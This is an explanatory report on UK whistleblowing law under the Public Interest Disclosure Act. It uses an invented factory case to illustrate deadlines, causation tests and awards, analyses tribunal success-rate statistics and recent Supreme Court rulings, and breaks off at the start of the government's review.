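# UK whistleblowing reform and the proposed Office of the Whistleblower

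## How UK law protects whistleblowers now

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of, usually through their work. In Great Britain, their main legal protection is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), which added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker makes a "protected disclosure" when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, on reasonable grounds, to a suitable recipient. An employer that punishes the worker for it breaks the law, and the worker can sue for compensation in an employment tribunal, a court-like body that hears disputes between workers and employers.

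PIDA began as a private member's bill with government support. Protect, a charity that advises whistleblowers and campaigns for reform, complains that Parliament rushed it through with little debate about whom it should protect. Parliament has since amended the rules, most heavily in 2013, but the basic design is the same. According to Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the Department for Business and Trade, PIDA aimed to give workers a route for disclosures, to protect and compensate those who use it, and to support a wider change in workplace culture. Of these aims, only protection comes with a remedy that a worker can enforce.

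The rules apply in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland makes its own employment law and has separate whistleblowing legislation.

### Who counts as a worker

PIDA protects "workers", a wider group than employees. Workers include people with an employment contract and people who have agreed to do work personally for someone who is not just a customer of their own business. For whistleblowing, Parliament extended the category to others, including agency workers and people on work experience. However, only employees can claim unfair dismissal. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, the business minister Dearden (2026) said that the 1996 Act protects workers from "detriment", meaning bad treatment because of a protected disclosure, and protects employees from dismissal as well.

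Who the law covers has changed case by case, usually because someone who had already lost a post paid to litigate the point. Protect lists several examples. A law firm partner who had raised concerns about money laundering and bribery went to the Supreme Court in 2014 to establish that partners could be workers. Chris Day, a junior doctor who had warned about understaffing, had to fight over whether the law covered him, because his hospital trust and a national training body shared responsibility for him. District Judge Claire Gilham needed human rights arguments to win protection because she held an office and had no ordinary contract. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, has found only a strong argument that the law might cover charity trustees.

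In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (April 2025), the Court of Appeal held that people applying for jobs outside the National Health Service (NHS) have no whistleblowing protection. Applicants for any NHS job are protected because Parliament made special provision for them in 2015. Whistleblowing law therefore prohibits an NHS hospital from rejecting an accountant for having once reported a fraud, but does not prohibit a bank from doing so. Genuinely self-employed contractors and most volunteers are also unprotected.

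Protect wants the law to cover "anyone in a work-related context who might see harm". When MPs proposed a wider definition during the passage of what became the Employment Rights Act 2025, the minister Justin Madders rejected it, citing "the plethora of unintended consequences and knock-on effects". Protect doubted that a flood of claims would follow, but neither side had much evidence about how many claims there would be.

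### What makes a disclosure protected

A disclosure has to convey information, and the worker has to hold two reasonable beliefs about it: that it tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind, and that making it is in the public interest. The government's April 2026 guidance for regulators, *Whistleblowing*, gives the listed kinds as:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
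- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely to happen. "Breach of a legal obligation" is the category workers can use most often, because so much misconduct breaks some legal rule. Conduct that breaks no rule and endangers no identifiable person is harder to fit into the list, however alarming a worker finds it.

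The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing that workers are protected for reporting, with effect from 6 April 2026. The government's web page *Your Whistleblowing Protections* explains that before then, a worker who reported sexual harassment had to argue that it came under an existing heading, such as danger to health and safety. It often did, so in practice the change mostly makes protection more certain.

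"Reasonable belief" requires less than proof. The worker must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable for someone with that worker's knowledge and position. A worker who is wrong keeps the protection if the mistake was reasonable. An expert may find this test harder to meet than a layperson, because a tribunal can expect an engineer to have checked things a receptionist could not.

Parliament added the public interest condition in 2013, mainly to stop workers from using whistleblowing law for disputes about their own contracts. The guidance gives four factors that a tribunal may weigh: how many people the disclosure serves, what interests are at stake and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. These factors come from *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed*, a 2017 case in which a director at an estate agency alleged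 that his employer was misstating its accounts to cut commission. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim because the alleged misstatements affected the pay of about a hundred other managers as well as his own. A disclosure made partly out of self-interest can therefore meet the condition, so long as the worker reasonably believes that it serves other people too. Since 2013, bad faith has not defeated a claim, but a tribunal can cut the compensation by up to a quarter for it.

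The conditions for protection become stricter as workers take their concerns further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the two beliefs above. A worker who tells a "prescribed person" (a regulator or other outside body that ministers have named for particular subjects) must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. The law protects disclosure to anyone else, such as a journalist, only if the worker is not acting for personal gain, the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances, and there is a special reason for it. For example, the worker may have already told the employer or a regulator, reasonably expect retaliation, or be reporting an exceptionally serious failure.

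An employer cannot contract out of any of these protections. A confidentiality clause is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

### An invented case: the first deadlines

Ellen has worked for fourteen months as a quality technician at a factory that makes chilled meals for hospitals. On Monday 14 September 2026 she emails the production manager about nine batches. Their recorded cooking temperatures exactly match the previous day's, and the factory's only probe thermometer was away for calibration on those dates. A week later the manager takes her off the paid Saturday shifts. On Friday 13 November the managing director dismisses her, citing repeated lateness.

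Ellen has seven days from the dismissal, until 20 November, to apply for interim relief, an emergency order for employees who allege that they were dismissed for whistleblowing or one of a few other forbidden reasons. A judge reviews the papers quickly, usually without hearing witnesses, and decides whether she is "likely" to win at the full hearing. Appeal judges have interpreted "likely" strictly, to mean a "pretty good chance" of success, clearly better than even, on every element of the claim. If she gets the order and the factory will not take her back, it must continue paying her until the case ends, and she keeps the money even if she loses.

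Interim relief is worth a great deal to a person with no income who may wait a long time for a hearing. But within seven days of losing her job, Ellen has to learn that it exists and set out a case strong enough to convince a judge on paper. The 2025 reforms lengthened the ordinary time limit for tribunal claims but left the seven-day limit unchanged, as Protect pointed out while the bill was still in Parliament. Interim relief also can't help Ellen over the Saturday shifts, because it is available only for dismissal.

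The ordinary time limit was three months until this autumn and is now six. According to Crossland Solicitors' summary of the changes, *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the longer limit applies only where the act, detriment or termination happened on or after 1 October 2026. Ellen therefore has until 12 May 2027 to claim for her dismissal. Her manager took away her shifts on 21 September, so the old limit applies to that complaint and runs out on 20 December 2026. She could argue that each lost Saturday was a new act in a series, which would extend the deadline, but a careful adviser would not rely on it.

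Before filing an ordinary claim, a whistleblower must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, which tries to broker a settlement. The time limit for filing is paused while it does so, for up to twelve weeks. This stage is not required for an interim relief application. Many claims are settled at Acas or later, without a judgment.

### Proving the disclosure

If the case does reach a hearing, Ellen first has to show that her email was a protected disclosure. It easily meets the requirement about who received it, because she wrote to her employer. It also easily meets the requirement about the kind of wrongdoing, because undercooked food endangers patients and false records probably breach food safety law.

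The factory's lawyers will probably look hardest at whether she gave information. If she had written only that "hygiene here is a disgrace", she would have made an accusation with too few facts to show anything. Her nine batch numbers and the calibration dates are plainly enough. Workers often lose on this point because they raised the matter in conversation, or in a long grievance mostly about something else, and cannot later say which words to which person amounted to the disclosure.

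The tribunal then asks whether she believed the records were false, whether that belief was reasonable given what she knew, and whether she reasonably believed that reporting them was in the public interest. The public interest is hardly in doubt, since hospital patients eat the meals. Even if the factory now produces a second thermometer that nobody had told her about, and the readings turn out to be real, she can still succeed. The tribunal does not need to decide whether anyone falsified the logs, and may well leave the question open.

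### Two tests of cause

Most such cases are disputes about why the employer acted, and the law applies a different test to each of the two complaints. For the lost shifts, which are a detriment, section 47B of the 1996 Act requires that the employer acted "on the ground that" the worker had made a protected disclosure. The Court of Appeal held in *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) that this test is met if the disclosure materially influenced the decision, meaning that it had more than a trivial influence, even if the employer also had stronger motives.

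Section 103A sets a stricter test for dismissal. For a claim to succeed, the disclosure must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal.

Suppose the evidence shows that Ellen had been late five times and received a final warning in August, before she wrote about the temperatures. In October she was late again. The managing director admits in the witness box that he might have let it go with someone else, but that after the email he was in no mood to. The production manager says he wanted punctual people on the Saturday shifts and was also annoyed about the email. The tribunal believes both men. No tribunal would assign percentages, but as a rough illustration, each decision was based 70% on lateness and 30% on the disclosure.

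Ellen wins her claim over the shifts because 30% is well above trivial, but she loses her claim over the dismissal because lateness was the principal reason for it. She therefore has a remedy for the smaller injury but not the larger one, even though the employer's motives were the same both times.

The burden of proof also differs between detriment and dismissal claims. In a detriment claim, once the worker has made out a case that calls for an answer, the employer must show the ground on which it acted. In a dismissal claim the employer normally has to show its reason too, but an employee without enough service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim must herself prove that she was dismissed for whistleblowing. Ellen, with fourteen months' service, is in that position. Even where the employer bears the burden, a tribunal that disbelieves its explanation does not have to accept the worker's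 and may find a different reason. Whistleblowers interviewed by Grant Thornton named the evidential burden among the obstacles to justice, understandably, since the evidence of motive lies in other people's thoughts and emails.

One further rule helps whistleblowers and another helps employers. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager hid the true motive for a whistleblower's dismissal behind invented poor performance, and the colleague who made the decision acted in good faith. The Supreme Court treated the hidden reason as the employer's. If Ellen's production manager had made up the lateness, the managing director's innocence would be no defence. However, courts let employers separate a disclosure from the way the worker made it. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), a head of internal audit had made protected disclosures, but her whistleblowing claim failed because the bank dismissed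 her for how she had criticised a colleague while making them. The distinction is real, since a disclosure does not license abuse. But few people report serious wrongdoing without upsetting anyone, so the distinction also gives well-advised employers a possible defence.

Protect has campaigned to change the dismissal test, and Liberal Democrat MPs proposed an amendment to do so in the committee on the 2025 bill. Madders replied that the same test governs a series of other automatic unfair dismissal claims, so he could not change it for whistleblowers without studying the effects elsewhere. Protect answers that whistleblowing law has long stood apart from the rest of employment law. Protect seems right on the narrow point, since Parliament could write a separate test into section 103A and leave the neighbouring sections alone. It is harder to say whether whistleblowers should have an easier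 test than, for example, an employee who alleges dismissal for trade union activity.

### What the tribunal can award

Suppose instead that the tribunal finds the disclosure to be the principal reason and Ellen wins both complaints. For the dismissal she gets a small basic award based on age, pay and length of service, which after fourteen months is about a week's pay. She also gets a larger award for what she lost. If she took home £480 a week, was out of work for 30 weeks and then found a job paying £60 a week less, a tribunal that allowed her 20 weeks of the shortfall would award £14,400 for the time out of work and £1,200 for the lower pay, or £15,600 in total. She has to show that she looked for work. The tribunal can also order the factory to take her back, but if the factory refuses, the tribunal can only award her more money.

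She gets seven Saturdays' pay for the shifts, say £700, and a sum for injury to feelings. Tribunals can compensate injury to feelings for a detriment but not for an unfair dismissal, however cruelly the employer carried it out.

In the mixed-motive version of the case, Ellen would receive £700 and some compensation for injured feelings, but nothing for losing her job. If she had waited past 20 December because she thought she had six months to bring every claim, she could have lost that money too.

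Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal is not capped. As of early December 2026, compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal still is. Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed*, a briefing for personnel managers, gives the cap as £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower. The cap ends on 1 January 2027. On the same day, the length of service an employee needs for an ordinary claim falls from two years to six months, according to the government's page *Unfair dismissal rights*.

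Whistleblowers have never needed a minimum period of service to claim under section 103A, so the January changes do not affect their main right. The changes do allow many more of them to claim ordinary unfair dismissal as well. If the factory had dismissed Ellen in January instead of November, she could have added an ordinary claim, and the tribunal would have asked whether dismissing her for lateness was fair and whether the factory followed a proper procedure. She might have won that claim even with lateness as the principal reason for her dismissal. The rule that makes short-serving employees prove the forbidden reason themselves should also apply to far fewer people, since it covers only those with no right to an ordinary claim. However, a worker who wins only the ordinary claim gets compensation without any finding that she suffered for speaking up.

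### Suing a colleague over a dismissal

Between 2018 and December 2026, employees could avoid the stiffer test. In 2013 Parliament had made workers personally liable for subjecting a whistleblowing colleague to a detriment, and had made their employer liable too. Section 47B(2) excludes cases where an employee's detriment "amounts to dismissal", but in *Timis v Osipov* (2018) the Court of Appeal read that exclusion narrowly. The law firm Irwin Mitchell explains in *Can an employee allege their dismissal is a detriment for whistleblowing?* that an employee could not bring a detriment claim directly against the employer for the dismissal, but could bring one against a co-worker who took part in the decision, and then hold the employer liable for the co-worker's actions.

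Ellen's case shows why this reading appeals to claimants. If the managing director's part in her dismissal were treated as a detriment, she would need to meet only the material influence test and could seek compensation for injury to feelings. She would also have a second defendant, which matters if the company is insolvent. There was also an argument of principle for the reading, since it would be odd for a manager to be personally liable for cutting a whistleblower's shifts but not for dismissing her.

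Two employees' claims tested *Osipov*, and the UK Supreme Court sets out the facts in its summary of the appeals, *Rice (Respondent) v Wicked Vision Limited (Appellant)* (2026). Ian Rice was head of UK sales at Wicked Vision until the company dismissed him in February 2021, ostensibly for redundancy. He alleged that the owner, Mr Strang, had really dismissed him for whistleblowing, and he asked to add a claim that the dismissal was a detriment for which the company was liable. He did not sue Strang. Gail Treadwell sought a similar amendment against Barton Turns Developments. In separate decisions, the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused Rice's amendment and allowed Treadwell's.

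The Court of Appeal heard the two cases together and ruled on 14 November 2025. *Whistleblowing dismissal as a detriment* (Ion, 2025) reports that Lady Justice Laing thought section 47B(2), properly read, barred both claims. But her court had to follow *Osipov*, so the employees won.

On 2 December 2026, a year after the employees had won, the Supreme Court allowed the employers' appeals and overruled *Osipov*. *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice* (Crane, 2026), a notice from the chambers of one of the winning barristers, summarises the reasoning. In law, dismissal is always the employer's act. The detriment rules and the unfair dismissal rules are separate, parallel parts of the 1996 Act, and an employee who complains of dismissal must use the unfair dismissal rules and can claim only against the employer. The judges recognised that the test of causation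 is stricter under those rules and regarded the difference as a result of Parliament enacting two regimes. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court rules employees cannot bring whistleblowing detriment claims based on dismissal* reports that the bar covers any detriment that "amounts in substance to dismissal", so an employee cannot avoid it by relabelling the complaint.

This interpretation of the wording is hard to fault, and the appeal judges had said much the same a year earlier, although they ruled the other way. This interpretation leaves the oddity about managers in place, and only Parliament can now remove it.

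Ellen can still sue both the production manager personally and the factory over the Saturday shifts. The factory would escape liability for his actions if it could show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent such treatment. Global Workplace Insider's *Conflict in whistleblowing protections* (2025) advises employers to prepare for this defence with clear wording in their whistleblowing policies. No such defence exists for a dismissal. The Supreme Court's ruling oddly leaves people with less secure contracts better protected in this respect, because the bar in section 47B(2) applies only to employees, since other workers cannot claim unfair dismissal. If Ellen had been a freelance technician with worker status and the factory had ended her contract from the same 70/30 mixture of motives, that would count as a detriment and she would win.

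### What the law leaves undone

Nearly everything in Ellen's story that involves the law happens after 13 November. Between the email and the dismissal, she had rights but nobody to enforce them. She could have filed a claim over the shifts while still employed, but it would have been against the people who decided her rota, and she would have waited months for a hearing. She could also have taken her worries to the Food Standards Agency, a prescribed person for food safety, which could have looked at the food but done little for her. Prescribed persons largely have no remit over retaliation and cannot generally protect anyone from it, which surprised some of the whistleblowers Grant Thornton interviewed. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the Commons in 2025 that the present law "provides only an after-the-event remedy for whistleblowers". Interim relief comes closest to an exception, but it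 is also available only after a dismissal.

The risk of having to pay compensation surely deters some employers from mistreating whistleblowers, and the workers this protects never appear in tribunal records or surveys. But the deterrent depends on claimants being able to sue and having a fair chance of winning, and few of them win.

The other gap is that the tribunal can do little about the temperature logs themselves. It decides whether Ellen reasonably believed they were false and whether the factory punished her for saying so. It has no inspectors, it cannot order a recall of the meals, and if the parties settle, it will never hear the evidence. Ellen can tick a box on the claim form to have the tribunal pass her allegations to a regulator, but by then she has lost her job and the meals have been eaten, and the regulator decides for itself what to do.

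The general law does not require anyone to investigate a whistleblower's concern. PIDA does not require employers to have or follow a whistleblowing procedure, although regulators impose such duties in some sectors. Prescribed persons must publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive and how many led to further action. Many of them, as Dearden told Parliament, are regulators with the power to investigate, but receiving a protected disclosure does not compel them to use it. Protect's *Responding to the publication of the government's Employment Rights Bill* asked for a duty on employers to investigate every whistleblowing report. Of the people who rang Protect's advice line in 2024, 40% said that their employer had ignored their concern, and 21% said that an investigation was under way. People ring a helpline when things have gone badly, so these figures cannot be generalised to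 all whistleblowers. They do show that a worker can meet every condition for a protected disclosure without anyone investigating the concern.

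## How often whistleblowing claims succeed

Lawyers and campaigners usually put the success rate of whistleblowing claims at 3% or 4%. Both figures come from official tribunal statistics and are shares of all claims closed, most of which were settled or withdrawn. Workers won about a quarter of the claims that tribunals decided at a hearing.

### Where the 4% comes from

Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a note for a law firm's clients, gives the 4% figure as a finding of the government's review. The government review's chapter on tribunals is less definite. Grant Thornton found success rates from 3% to 21% in earlier publications, and calculated a rate of 38% itself using a much broader definition of success.

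The 4% figure almost certainly comes from data for April 2020 to March 2021. In *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, the barrister Joseph England (2023) examined the official table of outcomes for that year. Of all the whistleblowing claims closed, workers won 3% at a hearing and another 1% by default judgment, which a tribunal can give when the employer does not defend the claim. People who quote 3% leave out the default judgments.

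These figures have remained in use because nothing replaced them for years. According to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the government stopped publishing tribunal data by type of claim from April 2021, when tribunals moved to a temporary database that held less information. The figures also cover an unusual year. Tribunals closed 39% fewer claims in July to September 2020 than a year earlier, probably because of the pandemic, according to the Ministry of Justice.

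Protect's *Impact report 2024* (2025) puts the success rate "for individuals reaching the tribunal stage" at 3%. This is correct if the stage begins when a worker files a claim, but workers whose claims reach a hearing are seven or eight times as likely to succeed.

### One year's claims, counted four ways

England's breakdown covers 1,961 claims, which he describes as claims made during the year. They are almost certainly the claims closed that year, because Grant Thornton notes that no count of new claims by type exists for it. The numbers in the last column are his rounded percentages multiplied by 1,961, so each could be off by about ten.

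| Outcome, 2020–21 | Share of claims closed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% | 647 |
| Withdrawn, including private settlements | 28% | 549 |
| Dismissed after the worker withdrew | 11% | 216 |
| Struck out | 10% | 196 |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% | 196 |
| Won at a hearing | 3% | 59 |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing | 2% | 39 |
| Default judgment for the worker | 1% | 20 |
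| Rejected by a judge on first reading, or other | 2% | 39 |

Start with everything closed. Workers won 59 hearings and got 20 default judgments, and 79 out of 1,961 is 4%.

Workers won 59 and lost 196 of the claims that went to a full hearing, a success rate of 23%. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 27%. The Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012) defined hearings a little more broadly, counting default judgments as wins and preliminary dismissals as losses. On that definition, workers won 79 of 314 claims, or 25%.

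The 4% and 25% rates differ because about 1,650 claims ended in some other way, more than 1,400 of them in an Acas settlement or a withdrawal. If Acas settlements count as successes, the rate rises to 37%. Grant Thornton presumably counted them this way to reach its figure of 38%, the average share of whistleblowing claims that ended "in favour of the employee" over the seven years to March 2021. The average for claims of all types was 42%. Because 37% and 38% are so close, the pandemic also seems not to have distorted the whistleblowing figures much.

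England also assumes that most of the withdrawn claims settled. Workers normally withdraw a claim when the two sides agree terms through their own lawyers, so he is surely right about some of them. But workers also withdraw when they run out of money or lose their nerve, and the official table doesn't separate these claims from the settled ones. If all 549 withdrawn claims had settled, 65% of claimants would have got something.

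*Employment tribunals* (Hornsey and Larter, 2026) points out that the official tables also count each complaint separately, and one person's claim often contains two or three. Suppose that Ellen, the quality technician in the invented case, had served long enough to add an ordinary unfair dismissal complaint, and had won only that one. She would have received compensation, but the statistics would have recorded her whistleblowing complaint as lost.

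### Studies of judgments

The other widely quoted rate is 12%. It comes from research that the all-party parliamentary group for whistleblowing, an informal group of MPs and peers, commissioned from the University of Greenwich. Vandekerckhove's *Making whistleblowing work for society* reports how tribunals in England and Wales handled whistleblowing cases between 2015 and 2018. Patient Safety Learning's summary page of the same title (2020) gives the sample as 603 cases. The researchers included only cases that reached a preliminary hearing, which excluded those the worker withdrew earlier.

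A rate calculated this way should fall between the other two, because the sample excludes early settlements but includes claims that failed before a full hearing. The 2020–21 statistics give the same rate if claims struck out or dismissed at a preliminary hearing are added to those decided at a full one: workers won 12% of the total. The study and the official figures are consistent, though the match may be partly luck, because tribunals strike out some claims without a hearing and sometimes describe claims as struck out when the worker had in effect abandoned them.

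When the research came out, Protect noted that the 12% figure does not show how many people settled, withdrew or resolved their cases. In the same study, Vandekerckhove found that tribunals sometimes rejected claims even after accepting that the worker had made a disclosure in the public interest. At least some whistleblowers therefore lose at a later step, such as proving why the employer acted as it did.

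The Law Gazette reported that earlier research found a 7% success rate at hearings for interim relief, the emergency order for dismissed workers.

### Unfair dismissal and discrimination claims

In England's figures for all types of claim in 2020–21, 8% of claims were won at a hearing and 5% were lost, so claimants won about 62% of full hearings, compared with 23% for whistleblowers. Race discrimination claimants did slightly worse than whistleblowers, winning 20% of hearings, with 3% of claims won and 12% lost.

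The ministry's 2011–12 statistics are detailed enough to calculate rates for several types of claim using the same method. They do not list whistleblowing separately, so the table below also includes the 2020–21 figures. All the rates use the ministry's broader definition of a hearing.

| Type of claim | Year | Wins as a share of all claims closed | Wins as a share of claims decided at a hearing |
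|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 2020–21 | 4% | 25% |
| Unfair dismissal | 2011–12 | 11% | 45% |
| Sex discrimination | 2011–12 | 2% | 31% |
| Disability discrimination | 2011–12 | 3% | 20% |
| Age discrimination | 2011–12 | 2% | 16% |
| Race discrimination | 2011–12 | 3% | 14% |

Given the nine-year gap, differences of a few points may not mean much. But whistleblowers clearly do much worse than people who claim ordinary unfair dismissal, and about as well as people who claim discrimination. The most likely reason is that whistleblowing and discrimination claims both depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove, whereas in an ordinary unfair dismissal case the employer has to justify the dismissal.

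Whistleblowing and discrimination claims also end in settlement or withdrawal at similar rates. Acas settlements and withdrawals together made up 61% of whistleblowing claims in 2020–21, 65% of disability claims and 56% of race claims, against 47% of all claims. Anyone who cites the 4% figure as evidence that whistleblowing law is uniquely broken therefore has to explain why discrimination law, which is not usually considered ineffective, produces similar results. But both may be too hard to use.

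### Lawyers, costs and delay

Legal aid does not cover whistleblowing claims unless the worker also alleges discrimination. Paterson says claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. Ellen's award for winning both her complaints was £16,300, excluding any compensation for injury to feelings, so legal costs at the bottom of that range could use up most of it.

Insurance doesn't always help. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that an insurer first wanted an expensive assessment of the claim's merits, which nobody could do properly until the employer had finished its grievance procedure. Another claimant went without a lawyer and said the case had cost nothing directly.

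Claimants who lose rarely have to pay the employer's legal costs as well. Research covered by the Law Gazette found that claimants in whistleblowing cases were four times as likely as employers to be ordered to pay costs. Excluding a single group case with 800 claimants, the 2011–12 statistics show roughly the same ratio for claims of every kind, with about 500 orders against claimants and 116 against employers. Tribunals closed 110,800 claims that year, so orders of either kind were rare, and the average order, again excluding the group case, was about £3,000.

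The Greenwich research links representation to results. A companion report, *#Legalsupportmatters Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal*, found that workers who claimed both whistleblowing detriment and discrimination had less success with each and were more likely to represent themselves. The higher rate of self-representation is a little surprising, since they are the ones who might qualify for legal aid. Protect highlighted the finding that women were less likely to have a lawyer and less likely to win.

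The report on combined claims suggests that the lower success rate has much to do with the lack of lawyers. That is plausible, because the law is technical and the employer nearly always has a lawyer. But lawyers also turn down cases they expect to lose, especially if they would be paid from the winnings. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if lawyers added nothing at the hearing, and comparing outcomes can't show how much.

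*'Office of the Whistleblower' needed to tackle retaliation* (Webber, 2020) reports the Greenwich finding that almost half of whistleblowing cases in 2018 took longer than two years. One reason, according to Solicitors Journal's *Blowing the whistle*, is that these cases often need a full panel instead of a single judge. A lawyer quoted in that article adds that costs rise while the parties wait, and that the other side can increase them.

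Waiting times have since grown longer. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), tribunals received 50,000 single claims (those brought by one person) in 2025/26 and closed 26,000. At the end of June 2026, 70,000 single claims were open, the most in the Ministry's current series. Tribunals closed 6,100 in the three months to June. At that pace, they would need nearly three years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim.

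Hornsey and Larter, who advise employers, say that tribunals often list hearings up to three years after the events, and often cancel them because no judge is available. They worry that employers' witnesses will forget what happened or move on. The delays cause the same problem for whistleblowers, who are usually also without a salary. Acas is also taking up to three months to pick up new cases, and Hornsey and Larter expect fewer settlements as a result. If they are right, a larger share of claims could end in a tribunal win without whistleblowers being any better off.

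### The recent rise in claims

*Employment tribunal claims* (Ollivent, 2026), an article for the law firm Linklaters, reports that whistleblowing claims rose by 134%, from 2,928 in 2023/24 to 6,842 in 2024/25. The same table also shows large increases in other claims, with unfair dismissal up 96% and disability discrimination up 112%.

Much of this growth is probably an artefact of how claims are recorded. Tribunals have been moving in stages to a new case-management system, and the official breakdown by type covers only the claims on that system, so every type appears to grow as more claims go onto it. The ministry calls year-on-year comparisons of case numbers "meaningless" until the numbers stabilise, and compares proportions instead.

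Whistleblowing claims still rose relative to unfair dismissal claims, from 27 per 100 in 2023/24 to 33 per 100 in 2024/25, an increase of about a fifth. Browne Jacobson's *Employment and workforce survey 2021* gives 2,827 whistleblowing claims for 2019/20, before the change of system. The incomplete count for 2024/25 is 6,842, so claims have more than doubled in five years, unless the new system classifies them very differently.

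Peninsula's *Employment tribunal statistics for July to September 2025 released* also shows whistleblowing claims rising, by 16% between two successive quarters of 2025, both counted on the new basis. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* shows individual disputes of all kinds rising by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025. Whistleblowing claims are growing somewhat faster than other disputes.

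It is unclear why whistleblower reports have risen. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, lists three explanations: channels for speaking up are working, companies are behaving worse, or AI tools let people complain more quickly.

Better reporting channels are a poor explanation for a rise in tribunal claims. A claimant says they suffered for reporting a concern, so better channels ought to produce more reports and fewer claims. They could still produce more of both if many more people spoke up and employers treated them no better. Worse conduct by employers could explain a general rise in disputes, but nobody has measured that conduct independently of the claims.

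More direct evidence about AI comes from guidance that the presidents of the employment tribunals issued in June 2026. Ollivent reports that the guidance linked AI tools to much longer filings and to a jump in applications for interim relief. There used to be about 20 of these applications a year, and most tribunals now receive about that many each month. A newly dismissed worker can now learn from a chatbot about the seven-day deadline, which many people used to miss, so some of the new applicants may well have good cases. Ollivent leaves open whether AI is making litigation more accessible or just increasing its volume.

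In Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success*, Matt Wishart, a litigator who acts for employers, says that many claims are workplace grievances "dressed up as whistleblowing", and that AI makes them sound credible until someone applies the legal test. He also sees tactical claims by people who haven't worked for their employer long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal.

Halborns supports this by reporting that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. At the old success rate of 3%, we would expect about 16 wins, so chance alone can't explain the result. Many more weak claims might lower the rate, but they are unlikely to bring it to zero in a few years. It seems more likely that most cases closed in the new system were recent ones that had settled or collapsed early, while the contested ones were still waiting for a hearing.

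When the service requirement for ordinary unfair dismissal falls in January, far fewer employees will have a reason to present a grievance as whistleblowing. If Wishart is right about tactical claims, whistleblowing claims should then fall relative to unfair dismissal claims.

### What a low success rate can prove

Some settlements are clearly not defeats for the worker, yet using the 4% as evidence that the law is failing means counting every claim that did not end in a judgment for the worker as a defeat. If the factory had paid Ellen £16,000 through Acas in January, she would have received about what a tribunal might award, perhaps two years sooner and with a smaller legal bill. The table would put that settlement in the same row as one for £500 that she accepted because she could not afford to go on.

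One whistleblower interviewed by Grant Thornton settled because tribunal judgments are searchable and future employers might find theirs. Others turned down settlement offers because they wanted their concerns aired in public. England suggests that employers may settle to keep a case out of the news, or simply to avoid the expense of a long hearing, since they are unlikely to recover their legal fees even if they win.

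The success rate at hearings has a different weakness, because the cases heard are not a fair sample of all claims. Protect notes that 31% of whistleblowing claims settled through Acas in 2018/19, and accepts that many good claims may settle while poorer ones, often brought without a lawyer, go to a hearing and lose. If both sides could predict the tribunal's decision, they would settle every clear case and fight only the close ones, and workers would win about half of those whether the law was generous or harsh. A success rate of a quarter suggests that claimants are too optimistic or that employers settle nearly every case they might lose, but it is weak evidence of how hard the law is to satisfy.

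Success rates leave out people who never claim. When the government introduced tribunal fees in July 2013, whistleblowing claims fell from 2,744 in 2012–13 to 2,212 in 2013–14, according to the Law Gazette. The fees ended in 2017, but the fall shows that cost deterred many people, and legal bills are far larger than the fees were. Nobody knows how strong the cases that were never brought were. If many were strong, the law is failing the people who could have brought them, and a higher success rate among those who do sue would not help them.

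So the 4% figure is weak evidence that the legal tests are too strict. The cost and delay figures are stronger evidence against the system, because a right that takes three years and a five-figure sum to enforce is of limited use even to someone who would win.

Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. Acas could publish anonymised settlement amounts, in bands, alongside what the workers had lost. If most whistleblowers recovered most of their losses, the 4% figure would matter little. The tribunals could ask people who withdraw whether they had agreed terms. The ministry could resume publishing figures on representation and break them down by type of claim. Learning about the claims that nobody brings would require a survey of workers who suffered retaliation and did not sue, with a lawyer's opinion on each case.

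The most useful evidence is in the published tribunal judgments. If most claims fail because the worker never made a protected disclosure, the main problem is Wishart's mislabelled grievances. If tribunals accept the disclosure but find another reason for the dismissal, campaigners are right to blame the test of cause and the burden of proof. In 2023 Grant Thornton tried to extract this kind of information from judgments between 2017 and 2023 with an AI model, but gave up because the results were too inaccurate. Models have improved a great deal since, and the exercise would be inexpensive to repeat, though somebody would need to check a sample by hand.

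## What the government's review found

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the first formal review of whistleblowing law in nearly ten years. Grant Thornton did the research, which a Labour government published in July 2025. The firm collected a lot of testimony about what goes wrong and more than sixty ideas for fixing it. It did not reach a conclusion on whether the law works or make any recommendations.

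### What the government asked

Ministers announced the review on 27 March 2023. Its terms of reference, the UK government's *Review of the whistleblowing framework* (2023), said the framework would be judged against PIDA's original aims. The Department for Business and Trade asked how the framework had helped workers make disclosures and how it had protected them. It also asked whether people could find information about the framework, what wider effects it had had, and what a good response to a disclosure looks like.

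That is a narrower question than what a whistleblowing law should do. Only one of PIDA's aims, changing workplace culture, comes close to addressing whether anyone investigates a concern.

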